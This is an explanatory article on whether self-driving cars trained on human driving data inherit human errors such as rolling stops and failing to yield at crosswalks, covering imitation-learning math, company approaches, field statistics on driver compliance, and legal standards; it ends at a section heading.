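# Do self-driving cars inherit the mistakes of the human drivers they learn from?

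## How a car learns to drive from people, and the argument about inherited mistakes

In a self-driving car, software steers, brakes and accelerates, and much of that software learns partly from recordings of people driving. Some of these cars, known as robotaxis, already carry passengers with no human driver. Late in 2024, Washington Post journalist Geoffrey Fowler described stepping into a marked crosswalk in San Francisco and watching for an approaching robotaxi to slow down. The car, which belonged to Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, drove past him. This happened to him often, according to *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024).

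Human drivers do the same thing, so the car may have picked up their mistakes along with their skill when it learned from them. Checking this requires knowing something about how the training works, and companies publish little about it.

### From recorded driving to a policy

The question of inherited mistakes concerns the driving policy, the part of the system that maps what the car perceives to what it does next. *A Survey on Autonomous Vehicle Control in the Era of Mixed-Autonomy* (Di and Shi, 2020) defines the policy as a function from states to actions, where a state is an observation of the surrounding traffic and an action is an acceleration and a steering angle. The function can be a formula or a neural network, which is a large calculation whose internal numbers engineers tune on examples. In many systems, separate perception software recognises that a shape at the kerb is a person.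 A failure in either the policy or the perception software can send a car through an occupied crosswalk.

Each example is a demonstration, a recording of the situation a human driver faced and what the driver did. Waymo's *Learning to Drive* (2018) describes in unusual detail how the company used demonstrations to train an experimental network named ChauffeurNet. The network received a top-down drawing of the scene that showed the map, the traffic lights, the speed limit, the other road users and the car's own recent path. It then produced a path of ten points along the road ahead, and training adjusted the network to bring this path closer to the one the human expert had taken. Waymo used the equivalent of about 60 days of expert driving.

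Training a policy to act as the demonstrations do is called imitation learning. The simplest version is behaviour cloning, in which the network predicts the human's action from the situation and engineers adjust it until the average mismatch is as small as they can make it:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(\pi_\theta(s_i),\,a_i\big)$$

Here $s_i$ is the $i$-th recorded situation, $a_i$ is what the human did in it, and $N$ is the number of demonstrations. The policy is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is its adjustable numbers, and $\ell$ measures how far the policy's action is from the human's. The expression after "min" is the training objective. Training minimises it here (other methods maximise an objective), so it defines what counts as success for the policy.

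Suppose a recorded driver makes a rolling stop, crossing the line at a stop sign at 5 miles an hour, and suppose $\ell$ is the squared difference in speed. A policy that also crosses at 5 has a mismatch of zero. A policy that halts, as the law requires, has a mismatch of 25, so training will push it towards the rolling stop. The formula doesn't include the traffic code, so the policy learns to obey the law only as far as the demonstrators did. Developers know about this limitation. In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a set of Waymo slides, Vanhoucke sums up the method as remembering what the expert did and copying it, and traces misalignment in models trained this way to "an incomplete or mis-specified objective".

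In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the policy learns by trial and error, usually in simulation. Training makes actions that earn rewards more likely and actions that earn penalties less likely. The policy can therefore depart from human behaviour, since a penalty for crossing a stop line without halting applies no matter how many people do it.

ALVINN, an early imitation system that Dean Pomerleau developed at Carnegie Mellon University and described in 1989, used a small neural network to steer a van from images of the road. Waymo lists it among the projects that ran into the main weakness of pure imitation, which is that the car drives smoothly only while the situation stays close to the training examples. More examples from more places should help, and they are cheap to collect from ordinary traffic. López, Gaidon and colleagues (2019) noted that imitation learning could in theory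 draw on large fleets of human-driven cars.

Tesla has such a fleet, because it collects recordings from the cars it sells to the public. Tesla says in *The Future of Transport* that it trained Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its driver-assistance system, on more than 100 years of driving scenarios from over six million vehicles. That is about 600 times ChauffeurNet's 60 days, if the two companies count the same way. The demonstrators in a fleet are also whoever bought the cars, whereas Waymo chose experts for ChauffeurNet.

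### Written rules, learned parts and end-to-end systems

The more of its driving a car learns from human demonstrators, the more those demonstrators matter. In the oldest designs, programmers write the driving rules by hand. A rule for stop signs might be to stop before the line, wait until the way is clear, and go. Such a car can still roll through a stop sign if someone wrote the rule loosely or the software fails, but it didn't learn the mistake from human demonstrators.

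Other parts of driving are harder to reduce to rules. Urmson (2024), in *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, gives the example of a freeway lane change. When the gap is tight, the right move depends on whether the driver behind is slowing to make room and how near the exit is, and no simple set of logical statements can determine it.

Urmson heads Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks, whose system mixes rules with learned parts. Bagnell (2024) explains how it works in *AI Alignment*. Many times per second, the software proposes a range of possible paths, ranks them and follows the best one. Most of the ranking comes from expert drivers. Engineers fit a function that scores every path so that the paths the experts took come out as the most probable. Fixed rules, which Aurora calls invariants, then constrain the choice. For instance, the truck must stop at red lights and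 must not leave the roadway. Such a system can inherit a human error only where no written rule covers the case or where the rule permits the error.

An end-to-end system uses a single network to turn raw sensor data into driving decisions, and training adjusts the whole network together. It has no separate planning module in which an engineer could write a rule about stop signs. Urmson predicted that builders of such systems would end up patching bits of code onto the output, for example to make the car stop at stop signs "rather than mimicking the common human behavior of rolling through them". Urmson is a developer who shares the worry about inherited mistakes, though he was also promoting a rival design.

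### Where Waymo, Tesla and Wayve stand

Waymo began with many specialised models and gradually moved to a few large ones, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). It has not adopted a pure end-to-end design, which its vice president Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios could not meet the company's safety bar. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned driver that generates paths, a simulator in which reinforcement learning trains that driver, and a separate onboard layer that verifies each path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer checks paths against physical limits and traffic laws.

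Human driving plays a smaller part in Waymo's training than it once did. Waymo says that it used to rely heavily on "high-quality manual driving data" and that its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage. The driverless miles may still carry some human influence, since the policies that drove them descend from ones that learned from people. An automated critic flags poor driving in those miles, and Waymo then generates better alternatives for the car to train on. Whether an inherited behaviour survives would therefore depend on whether the critic counts it as poor. Waymo says that the critic assesses compliance with traffic law, comfort and progress, but not how it weighs them against each other. Neither post gives the share of human demonstrations in current training or lists the laws that the onboard layer enforces. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous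 cars face scrutiny*, described the first post as revealing "a little more" of the company's secret sauce.

Tesla relies on imitation more openly. In version 12 of its software, it replaced most of its hand-written driving code with a trained network. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) describes a live-streamed demonstration of that version. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, wrote in October 2025 that one network now turns sensor data into driving commands. He presented learning from people as an advantage, writing that from human data "the robots learn values that are aligned with what humans value" (quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*).

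In *Article 39*, its submission for approval in Europe, Tesla states that the network learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans", and that this makes it incompatible with rules-based regulation. Tesla also asks for permission for the car to exceed the detected speed limit where the surrounding traffic makes a higher speed appropriate. As evidence, it offers 708 samples of European driving in which the car was over the limit. In 98 percent of the high-speed cases, the car went no faster than the median of the traffic around it. Tesla is comparing the car with other drivers, and it defends exceeding the posted limit as appropriate driving. The submission's summary of the request does not make clear whether the car learned to speed from the people whose driving it imitates or follows a setting that engineers chose.

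Tesla also uses reinforcement learning at a later stage of training. Its August 2026 release notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.21.5* (2026), mention an upgrade to this stage, with added rewards for "better proactive safety" around small animals. The notes do not list all the rewards. Tesla's public descriptions also leave unclear how it decides which of its owners' driving is high quality. It seems to select only a small fraction, because Elluswamy said the fleet produces 500 years of driving every day, about five times the total that Tesla elsewhere gives for its training data.

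Wayve, a British company, also trains end to end but learns from different drivers. Its early prototype could drive around the block after training on less than 40 hours of driving that employees recorded in Cambridge, according to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*. The University of Cambridge says the training data now amount to tens of petabytes from the company's safety drivers, the staff who sit behind the wheel during tests. Co-founder Alex Kendall said in February 2026 that Wayve does not rely on high-definition maps or hand-coded safety rules (Fortune, 2026). A funding announcement on the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan website credits the company with a "safety-by-design architecture", but that phrase leaves unclear whether anything on board can overrule the network. Wayve's cars have carried paying passengers in London since 3 September 2026, with a licensed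 driver in each, according to The Next Web's *Britain built a legal route to driverless taxis in May*. To judge the software by the cars' visible mistakes, an observer would also need to know how often the driver stepped in.

Di and Shi complained in 2020 that companies would not reveal how they program their test cars to deal with other road users. The newer accounts outline each system, but an outsider cannot use them to trace a particular manoeuvre to its cause.

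### The argument in four premises

Let E stand for an error and S for a situation in which it occurs. The argument that self-driving cars inherit human mistakes then runs as follows:

1. Human drivers commonly make error E in situation S.
2. Engineers train the policy to match what drivers do in S.
3. The matching succeeds, so the policy does E in S.
4. Nothing later in training or in the car removes E.

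If all four hold, the car does E in S. But they must all hold for the same error in the same car, and a company could easily have removed one human error and left another.

The link between the first two premises is weak because "drivers" can mean two groups of people. Premise 1 is about motorists in general, while premise 2 is about the people whose driving the company recorded and kept. Waymo reported that a network trained purely by imitation learned to respond properly to stop signs and traffic lights, presumably because its expert drivers did. In a simulator, the finished ChauffeurNet came to a full stop at a stop sign, but not after engineers deleted the sign from the scene. Imitation produces rolling stops only if the demonstrators make them. But Bagnell points out that even experts make mistakes in rare situations they have never met, and gives this as a reason for writing some rules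 by hand.

Premise 3 assumes that the training works. If it does, and the demonstrators erred, the policy makes the same errors in similar situations. These are inherited errors. If the training works poorly, the policy can also make copying errors, where it goes wrong because it badly reproduced what its demonstrators did right. Waymo's purely imitative network, for example, got stuck behind a parked vehicle, which its experts had not set out to teach. Copying errors can also arise when the human and the car can see different things. *IGDrivSim* (2024), a benchmark built on recorded human driving, restricts what a simulated car can observe, and under those restrictions behaviour cloning struggled to learn good driving from human experts. More faithful copying reduces copying errors but not inherited ones.

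Waymo and Aurora in effect deny premise 4 for any errors that their written rules and onboard checks cover. Tesla's reinforcement learning could also make the premise false for any error that lowers the policy's reward enough. Both replies are plausible in general, but they are hard to confirm for a given error because the companies have not published their full rules or rewards.

The behaviour of the robotaxi that passed Fowler is consistent with the argument's conclusion, but it could have other causes. The car's perception software might have missed him. The policy might have misjudged whether he meant to cross, in a way that careful human drivers would not. Engineers might also have decided that the car need not stop for every pedestrian, to keep traffic flowing. An inherited error is by definition caused by the demonstrations, so one can test for it by removing the error from them, retraining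 the policy, and checking whether the car still makes it. Only the company can run that test on its own cars. Everyone else has to rely on experiments with other policies and on comparing where people and the cars make mistakes.

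## What counts as a human driving error, and how common such errors are

The first premise in the argument about inherited mistakes is that human drivers commonly make some error E in a situation S. Whether that is true depends on what counts as an error. Under a legal standard, an error is anything the traffic code forbids. Under a standard of custom, it is anything other road users in that place neither expect nor accept. Under a standard of harm, it is anything that makes a crash more likely or more severe.

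Local custom is a poor standard for deciding whether self-driving cars inherit human errors. If driving the way nearly all drivers in a town do is correct by definition, common errors hardly exist, and a car that copies the majority makes none. Anyone who worries that self-driving cars pick up bad habits must be judging those habits by the law or by the risk they add, and an act can fail one of those tests while passing the other.

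### Three cases where the standards disagree

Suppose a driver rolls through a four-way stop that looks empty at 2 miles an hour. This is illegal in California, where the DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* tells drivers to make "a full stop" at the line, though by custom it is ordinary driving. The added risk depends on whether the junction really is empty. If the driver has checked every approach and is right, the roll endangers almost nobody, but if they have overlooked a cyclist, stopping would have given them a little longer to notice.

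As worded, section 21950 of the California Vehicle Code lets a driver pass someone who is waiting at the kerb beside a marked crosswalk with no traffic signal. It requires drivers to yield to a pedestrian who is "crossing the roadway within any marked crosswalk", or within an unmarked one at an intersection, and a person standing on the kerb is not yet crossing. Sergeant Brian Pennings of the California Highway Patrol explained the rule the same way in ABC30's *Know the Road with the CHP*. He said drivers must yield once the pedestrian enters the road, but must also be alert to people who might be about to.

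The section also requires pedestrians not to "suddenly leave a curb" into the path of a car that is dangerously close. That doesn't excuse the driver, who must still take due care and slow down as much as the pedestrian's safety requires. Fowler had already stepped into the crosswalk when the Waymo car drove past him, so the duty to yield applied, at least if he hadn't stepped out right in front of it.

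The DMV's handbook advises drivers that a pedestrian who makes eye contact is ready to cross, and that they should yield. A driver who makes eye contact with a waiting pedestrian and drives on ignores this advice but does not break the law, going by the wording of section 21950. The danger is that the pedestrian steps into the road just as the car arrives.

The last case is a driver who keeps to the speed limit while everyone else goes faster, which is legal but not customary. The effect on risk is harder to judge, because cars coming up behind must brake or change lanes, but the slower car can stop in a shorter distance and would hit anything less hard. The New Jersey Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Portable Stop Signs* (2022) cites speeding as a factor in 26 percent of traffic deaths in 2017. A policy that learned to speed from the surrounding traffic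 would inherit an error by the legal standard, but not by the customary one.

### How often drivers stop at stop signs

Some errors are habits, in which many drivers break the same rule. Others are lapses, which are occasional individual failures such as missing a sign while looking at a phone. The difference matters for a car that learns from recordings of human driving, because habits appear in a large share of the recordings and lapses appear in very few.

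*Compliance with Legal Regulations* (Feest, 1968) reported that drivers at three stop signs in Berkeley, California, were much less likely to stop fully when there was no cross traffic. With cross traffic, 78 percent of 72 drivers stopped fully. Without it, 14 percent of 391 did, while 62 percent made a rolling stop, 21 percent slowed only slightly, and 4 percent did not slow down. In 1934 Floyd Allport had reported that about three-quarters of 2,114 drivers stopped fully, but he counted only drivers who met cross traffic, most of whom would have had to stop anyway.

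Several researchers have since made similar counts. *Stop Sign Compliance*, a round-up on an Arizona cycling-law website, lists some of them, and Scoop's *Research shows drivers mimic bad stop sign behavior* gives figures from New Zealand. The New Jersey centre made the largest count cited here, in which a single trained observer classified 9,146 vehicles at one all-way stop in New Brunswick.

| Place and date | Drivers making a full stop | Which drivers count | Source |
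|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, California, 1960s | 14% | Those with no cross traffic | Feest |
| Canada, published 1986 | 24% | Those with no conflicting traffic; a stop had to last two seconds | *Stop Sign Compliance* |
| Four residential junctions, 17-year series published 1997 | 37%, falling to 1% | Those at T-junctions with signs meant to slow traffic | *Stop Sign Compliance* |
| Gwinnett County, Georgia, 1997 | 7% | Those at all-way stops | *Stop Sign Compliance* |
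| Portland, Oregon, 2006–2007 | 22% | Motorists in a city count | *Stop Sign Compliance* |
| New Brunswick, New Jersey, 2019 | 30% | All, including those who had to stop for other cars | New Jersey Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center |
| New Zealand | 17% | Those with no obvious conflicting traffic | Scoop |

The lowest figure comes from the 17-year series by John Trinkaus, a business-school professor in New York who observed the same junctions repeatedly. Rolling stops also fell there, from 34 percent to 2 percent, according to Overdrive's *The improbable fruits of annoyance*, so by the end about 97 percent of drivers made neither a full stop nor a rolling one. But the authorities had put up these signs to discourage speeding and through traffic, without the engineering grounds that normally justify a stop sign. Drivers tend to disregard such signs, so the series is poor evidence that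 stopping has collapsed everywhere. The highest figure, 30 percent in New Brunswick, includes some drivers whom cross traffic forced to stop, because the observer recorded only pedestrians. Before the city added an extra sign, 42 percent of drivers stopped fully when a pedestrian was present and 24 percent when none was.

Observers also find it hard to tell a slow roll from a stop, or a fast roll from no stop. Duhn, Dirks and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Stop Lines*, filmed 16 intersections in Minnesota before and after workers painted a stop line. At several sites, the students coding the video recorded a suspicious number of drivers as ignoring the sign. The team then timed the cars over 30 feet and concluded that at least some of these drivers had slowed and rolled through. Even after that correction, only a small fraction of drivers stopped at one quiet residential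 intersection.

Most of this behaviour looks like habit. Feest saw only one driver who seemed to have overlooked the sign, and that driver came in fast and nearly hit a crossing car. Drivers with passengers made full stops about twice as often as drivers alone (21 percent against 10), which would be odd if the drivers who didn't stop had failed to see the sign. The New Brunswick study tested this more directly by counting cars with and without an extra portable stop sign between the lanes. If drivers had been missing the existing signs, the extra one should have produced more full stops. Instead, full stops fell and partial stops became more common. The share of drivers who never slowed did fall, from 8.1 to 6.3 percent, so a few may have been missing the existing signs.

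The New Zealand researchers found that people also pick up the habit of not stopping at stop signs from each other. Drivers were less likely to stop when the car in front had not stopped, but a car that did stop made no difference. In Massey University's *Stop sign behaviour causes concern*, Andrew Gilbey argued that this suggests drivers consciously decide not to stop, since if they were copying automatically, they would also copy drivers who stopped.

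It is less clear how much harm rolling stops do. The New Jersey centre cites research that attributes 70 percent of collisions at stop signs to driver violations, particularly failing to stop. *Stop Sign Compliance* quotes a study of rural two-way stops that instead traced most crashes to drivers who did not see an approaching car or misjudged its speed. The settings differ, and the word "violation" may cover different acts. A driver who never noticed the sign and one who knowingly rolled past it have both failed to stop, so a crash total that counts them together can't show how dangerous rolling is. For rolling stops, Premise 1 is therefore well supported if an error is defined as breaking the law, but much less so if it is defined by harm.

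The counts also give a rough way to recognise an inherited error. The typical driver in Berkeley slowed to between 2 and 10 miles an hour, so a self-driving car that goes through an empty junction at 5 miles an hour is doing what most people there did. The habit of rolling through stop signs is a poor explanation for a car that crosses at 30.

### How often drivers yield at crosswalks

The yield rate is the share of encounters in which a vehicle gives way to a pedestrian who is crossing or waiting to cross. It can be very low at crosswalks without signals. The New Jersey centre cites a 2018 study which found that signs placed in the roadway at crosswalks raised the yield rate from under 20 percent to over 60 percent at most sites. The study was small, but such a large increase means that human yield rates can vary within a town depending on how each crossing is laid out, so there is no single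 rate to compare a robotaxi with.

A low yield rate also doesn't necessarily mean that many drivers are breaking the law. If four in five drivers pass a pedestrian standing on the kerb, all of them may be complying with section 21950, though most would probably be breaking it if the pedestrian were already in the road. A researcher who counts both as failures to yield is measuring something closer to courtesy, or to the pedestrian's experience, than to compliance with the law.

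A pedestrian's race can also affect whether drivers yield. In *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2015) had six trained men, three Black and three white, each cross alone at a marked crosswalk without a signal. Observers counted the cars that went by before one yielded. Over 88 crossings and 173 drivers, twice as many cars passed the Black men, who waited 32 percent longer. With only three men in each group, an individual's manner could account for part of the gap. The researchers warn, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Racial Bias Extends to the Crosswalk*, that they can't identify the source of the bias because they did not question or test the drivers.

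The pattern may depend on the neighbourhood. Denning's *The Role of Race—and Brain Science—in Pedestrian Fatalities* describes another experiment, which used one crosswalk in a high-income area and one in a low-income area. When a Black woman was in the roadway, more cars drove through the high-income crosswalk than the low-income one, but for a white woman the difference was not significant. The researchers considered driving through while someone was in the roadway more serious than failing to stop for someone on the pavement, and California's statute makes the same distinction.

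So a habit can be unfair as well as unlawful or risky. A recording of one driver passing one Black pedestrian may show nothing illegal or unusual. The bias appears only when someone compares many such recordings, so a company that checked its demonstrations one at a time for bad driving would probably miss it.

### Whether a machine should follow the law or the custom

A developer who finds that most people roll through stop signs has to decide whether the car should do the same. This question is older than current training methods. *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (2012) describes a vehicle blocking a lane beside a continuous line. A human driver waits a while, checks that the opposite lane is clear, then crosses the line to go around the vehicle. A computer that strictly obeyed the rule would wait until the obstacle moved. The paper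 proposed giving the car enough reasoning ability to decide when to relax a rule.

*Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021) argues that even the best human drivers sometimes break rules, so a car that never does may be difficult to share a road with, and developers may need to train cars in "strategic rule breaking". Much of the difficulty is in predicting what the car will do. At Feest's rates, a driver following another car to an empty Berkeley junction would see it stop fully about one time in seven. If the follower is already looking left and right for a gap, a full stop ahead could lead to a rear-end collision. This is a reason to expect such collisions even when nobody is reckless, but it doesn't show how often they happen.

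Following custom also helps keep traffic moving. A car that stopped for every person near a kerb would stop for people waiting for a bus or talking to a friend, and the cars behind it would have to stop too. Section 21950 forbids pedestrians to delay traffic unnecessarily. Good drivers avoid needless stops by judging who means to cross, but no statute explains how to make that judgement.

Supporters of strict obedience can argue that even if drivers expect the car ahead to roll through a stop sign, a full stop need not cause a rear-end collision. The self-driving car can brake early and gently so that the driver behind sees the stop coming. Drivers should also leave enough room for the car ahead to stop, and both cars have usually slowed already. This argument is weaker on a fast road, where a car traveling at the speed limit may surprise people who come up behind it.

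*No driver, No Regulation?* (2022) argues that automated cars must follow traffic law strictly, as human drivers do, because differences between the two would make traffic less predictable and cause misunderstanding and disorder. This reasoning works for laws that most people keep, such as driving on the correct side of the road. It fails at stop signs, where field counts show that drivers roll through more often than they stop fully, so a car meant to behave as people do would roll through too.

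A better argument for obeying the law is that pedestrians rely on drivers to do so. The California Supreme Court held in one case that a man crossing in a crosswalk with the signal had no duty to look behind him for an approaching driver and was entitled to assume that the driver would yield. Pedestrians also rely on drivers they can't see. Under another California rule, which the City of San Ramon's *Additional Vehicle Code Sections* summarises, vehicles behind one that has stopped for a pedestrian must also stop and may not pass it. Someone who steps out in front of the stopped car is trusting the driver in the next lane to know this rule.

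Custom, by contrast, often depends on signals between people. The City of Fairfield, also in California, strongly encourages pedestrians to make eye contact with approaching drivers, but a robotaxi has no driver. Blind pedestrians can't make eye contact with any driver, so the DMV handbook gives people with white canes or guide dogs the right of way at all times. Everybody can know this rule in advance, so it protects people who can't negotiate with drivers.

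Legal liability also puts a company in a different position from a driver. Police in Berkeley rarely enforced the full stop on its own, and only 617 of 22,158 citations for moving violations in 1966 were for stop signs. Feest remarked that the "living law" arguably permitted a rolling stop, even though the written law did not. A company can't count on the same tolerance. If its engineers chose the rolling stop, or noticed it and left it in, there may be a record of the decision, and the company can hardly blame a crash on a moment's inattention. The public doesn't seem inclined to make allowances either. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) quotes people who complain of robotaxis running a stop sign and failing to yield at crosswalks, both of which human drivers do every day.

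Some human drivers are more careful than others, so a pedestrian at a bad corner will eventually meet one who stops. If every car in a fleet runs the same policy and that policy misjudges the corner, every car that reaches it will repeat the mistake. The New Zealand result is also worrying, because human drivers there copied the cars that failed to stop but not the ones that stopped. A fleet that failed to stop could therefore make human driving worse, and one that stopped might not improve it.

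Defenders of custom can fairly reply that uniformity also lets a developer decide exactly when the cars may roll through a stop sign, for example only when the sensors have a clear view of every approach. The developer can then test that condition thousands of times, which no one can do with human drivers. A fleet with such a rule might roll more safely than people do. But a pedestrian at the corner can't see which condition the software has applied. And if a full stop serves no purpose there, the local authority can change the sign. Duhn and colleagues similarly recommend that, where visibility is poor, engineers consider whether the intersection should have a stop sign, a yield sign or no sign.

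In interviews for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), several specialists wanted automated cars to adapt to local practice, such as regional customs about yielding. One insisted that the cars should obey the law even where human drivers routinely ignore it, as at some roundabouts. The two views are easier to reconcile if the choice depends on how much obeying the law would delay the car. The case for following custom is strong when a lane is blocked and a car that obeyed the law could not continue its journey, but weak at a stop sign, where obeying takes only a few seconds.

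If the law is the standard, developers still have to get a trained policy to follow it. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that automated cars break traffic laws mainly because they learn from data, with nothing equivalent to the knowledge exam and road test that people must pass. The field counts suggest an exam would not be enough. Feest noted that California gave every applicant for the driver's exam a pamphlet with three paragraphs calling for a full stop, yet about six in seven of the drivers he watched didn't make one when the way was clear. The 2026 paper's proposal is more demanding than an exam because it converts legal provisions into constraints on what the car may do.

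## Which human errors a copying system keeps

Premises 2 and 3, that engineers train the policy to match human drivers and that they succeed, are simple when every driver does the same thing. But at a real stop sign some drivers halt and most roll through, so the policy has to match a mixture of behaviors, and engineers can define "matching" in several ways. Even if training works perfectly, with unlimited data and a network that can fit any pattern, different definitions produce cars that drive differently.

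### One stop sign, copied four ways

Suppose a company records 1,000 passes at one stop sign, and the policy's inputs are the same in all of them. The driver stops fully in 200 passes and rolls across the line at 5 miles an hour in the other 800. These numbers are hypothetical, though a 20 percent share of full stops is within the range that observers have found.

If the policy outputs a single speed $v$, and the loss is the squared difference from the human's speed, training minimises

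$$L(v)=0.2\,v^2+0.8\,(v-5)^2$$

The loss is lowest at the mean of the recorded speeds, 4 miles an hour. The car therefore never stops, and it crosses the line at a speed that none of the drivers chose. Its average loss is 4, while a policy that always halts has an average loss of 20, so an engineer who looked only at the loss would rate the lawful policy as five times worse. If the loss is the absolute difference instead, it is lowest at the median, 5 miles an hour. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of how machines learn to act in the physical world, lists this averaging of distinct strategies separately from errors in fitting the data. It also recommends checking policies on whole runs of a task, because demonstrations may contain errors and a low loss does not guarantee success.

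Engineers can avoid the averaging by having the network give a probability to each possible action. The usual loss is then cross-entropy, which penalises the network for giving a low probability to what the human did. If $q$ is the probability that the network gives to rolling, training minimises

$$L(q)=-0.8\ln q-0.2\ln(1-q)$$

and the minimum is at $q=0.8$. The network now describes the drivers exactly, but the car still needs a rule for turning the probabilities into an action.

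One rule, called sampling, is to draw an action at random according to the probabilities. The car then stops on 20 percent of passes, as often as the people did. Another rule is to take the most likely action. The car then rolls every time, so the whole fleet adopts a habit that 80 percent of the drivers had, even though the network learned correctly how people drive.

A setting called temperature, written $\tau$, covers the range between these two rules. It changes the probability of each action $a$ to

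$$p_\tau(a)=\frac{p(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/\tau}}$$

where the sum runs over all the possible actions. At $\tau=1$ this is plain sampling, and as $\tau$ falls towards zero it approaches the likeliest action. At $\tau=0.5$ the formula squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. The squares are 0.64 for rolling and 0.04 for stopping, so the car rolls on 0.64/0.68 of its passes, or about 94 percent.

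Now suppose the error is a lapse. At a red light, 990 of 1,000 drivers stop, and the other 10 are distracted and drive through at 30 miles an hour. A system that always picks the most likely action removes the lapse completely. Sampling at temperature 0.5 cuts it from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. A system trained to minimize squared error predicts the mean speed, 0.3 miles an hour, so the car creeps over the line every time but never drives through at speed.

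| How the policy chooses | Habit: 80% of drivers roll | Lapse: 1% of drivers run the light |
|---|---|---|
| Mean speed (squared error) | Rolls every time, at 4 mph | Creeps every time, at 0.3 mph |
| Sampling | Rolls 80% of the time | Runs the light 1% of the time |
| Temperature 0.5 | Rolls 94% of the time | Runs the light 0.01% of the time |
| Likeliest action | Always rolls | Never runs the light |
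| Temperature 2 | Rolls 67% of the time | Runs the light 9% of the time |

In the last row, raising the temperature would make the car roll through the stop sign less often, but it would also make the car run about nine times as many red lights as the people it learned from. Temperature makes common actions more or less common, whether or not they are errors. A lower temperature would also remove a rare good action, such as giving way at a crosswalk where only one driver in ten does.

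Premise 3 needs rewording, because a policy that matches its drivers perfectly does not necessarily make their errors at their rate. If it favours the most likely action, it keeps or amplifies errors that most drivers share and drops errors that few drivers make in any one situation. Self-driving cars should therefore roll through stop signs like people but rarely miss a red light through anything resembling distraction. Crash records offer a way to test the prediction about distraction.

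### How the network divides up the actions

The example treats all 800 rolls as one action, but real drivers roll at many speeds. Suppose 100 of the rolls happen at each whole speed from 2 to 9 miles an hour, and the network gives each speed its own probability. A full stop, with 200 cases, is then the most common single action. A policy that takes the most likely action would stop every time, even though four out of five drivers rolled.

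Something similar could happen with real data. When there was no cross traffic, 62 percent of the Berkeley drivers rolled, usually at 2 to 10 miles an hour, and 14 percent stopped fully. If the rolling drivers were spread evenly over that range, each band of one mile an hour would contain less than 8 percent of all drivers, fewer than stopped fully. A network that picked the more common of "stop" and "roll" would therefore roll more often than the drivers did, while one that picked the most common narrow band of speed might happen to stop fully.

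Some networks output a bell curve of possible accelerations or speeds instead of a set of separate actions. Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020) modeled highway drivers this way in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. Each network gave a mean and a spread for acceleration and turning, and the simulated car drew its action from the curve. The bell curve that best fits the 1,000 stop-sign speeds has a mean of 4 miles an hour and a standard deviation of 2. Sampling from it gives a speed of zero or less only about 2 percent of the time, and a speed above 5, faster than any of the drivers, about 31 percent of the time. The network must therefore be able to represent two separate peaks for plain sampling to reproduce the drivers' 20 percent rate of full stops.

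The result also depends on how often the policy makes a choice. The 20 percent figure applies if it chooses once per approach, for instance by sampling a whole path. A policy that sampled a new action ten times a second might brake at one moment and roll on at the next, and end up closer to the average than to either kind of driver.

Only some of these choices are public. Aurora's method of following the top-ranked path resembles the rule of always taking the most likely action. Tesla, Waymo and Wayve have published little about the loss used to train their current systems or how their cars choose among likely actions. So even an outsider who knew how every driver in a company's data behaved could not calculate how often its cars would roll through stop signs.

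### Conditions that the policy can see

In practice, the 1,000 situations would differ, and a policy can use any difference that appears in its inputs. Suppose the 200 drivers who stopped were exactly those who could see a car crossing. The policy can then match every driver by stopping when there is cross traffic and rolling at 5 miles an hour when there is none. Within each condition, the mean, the most likely action and the sampled action are the same, because every driver did the same thing.

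The policy has learned to stop at stop signs only when something is crossing, although the traffic code requires a full stop every time. A tester who watched the car only at busy junctions would see it stop every time and might conclude that it obeys stop signs. The learned rule also depends on the car noticing whatever is crossing, so it doesn't protect anyone the car has missed, as a full stop would.

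Berkeley's drivers followed a looser version of this rule, since most stopped fully when there was cross traffic and few did when there was none. A policy that learned from them and always made the more common choice would stop fully every time there was cross traffic and never when there was none. It would break the law less often than its drivers when there was cross traffic and more often when there was none.

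Small differences in how people respond can become absolute in the same way. Suppose drivers yield to one group of pedestrians 55 percent of the time and to another group 45 percent of the time. A policy that can tell the groups apart and takes the most likely action will always yield to the first group and never to the second. Goddard and colleagues' experiment suggests that race affects whether drivers yield, though it does not show that any car has learned to do this. Whether a car would learn it depends partly on its inputs. An end-to-end network receives camera images, from which it could in principle detect race, while separate perception software might pass on only a pedestrian's location.

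Other conditions that affect human drivers are missing from the policy's input. Drivers in Berkeley stopped more often when they had passengers, but a recording of the road doesn't show who is in the car. A policy trained on such recordings can learn only the average stopping rate across drivers with and without passengers.

A driver's mood or hurry is in between these two cases, because recent behaviour partly reveals it. Tarun Kumar S (2026) measured a similar effect in chess in *Otter*, by training a network to predict human players' moves. Showing the network the last 20 moves as well as the board raised its accuracy by 5.24 percentage points, and adding the time control and the clock raised it by another 2.38. ChauffeurNet also received the car's own recent path as an input. A driver still going fast near the stop line is presumably less likely to stop, so a policy with this input could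 learn to continue a rolling stop it has already begun.

### Chess models that outplay their teachers

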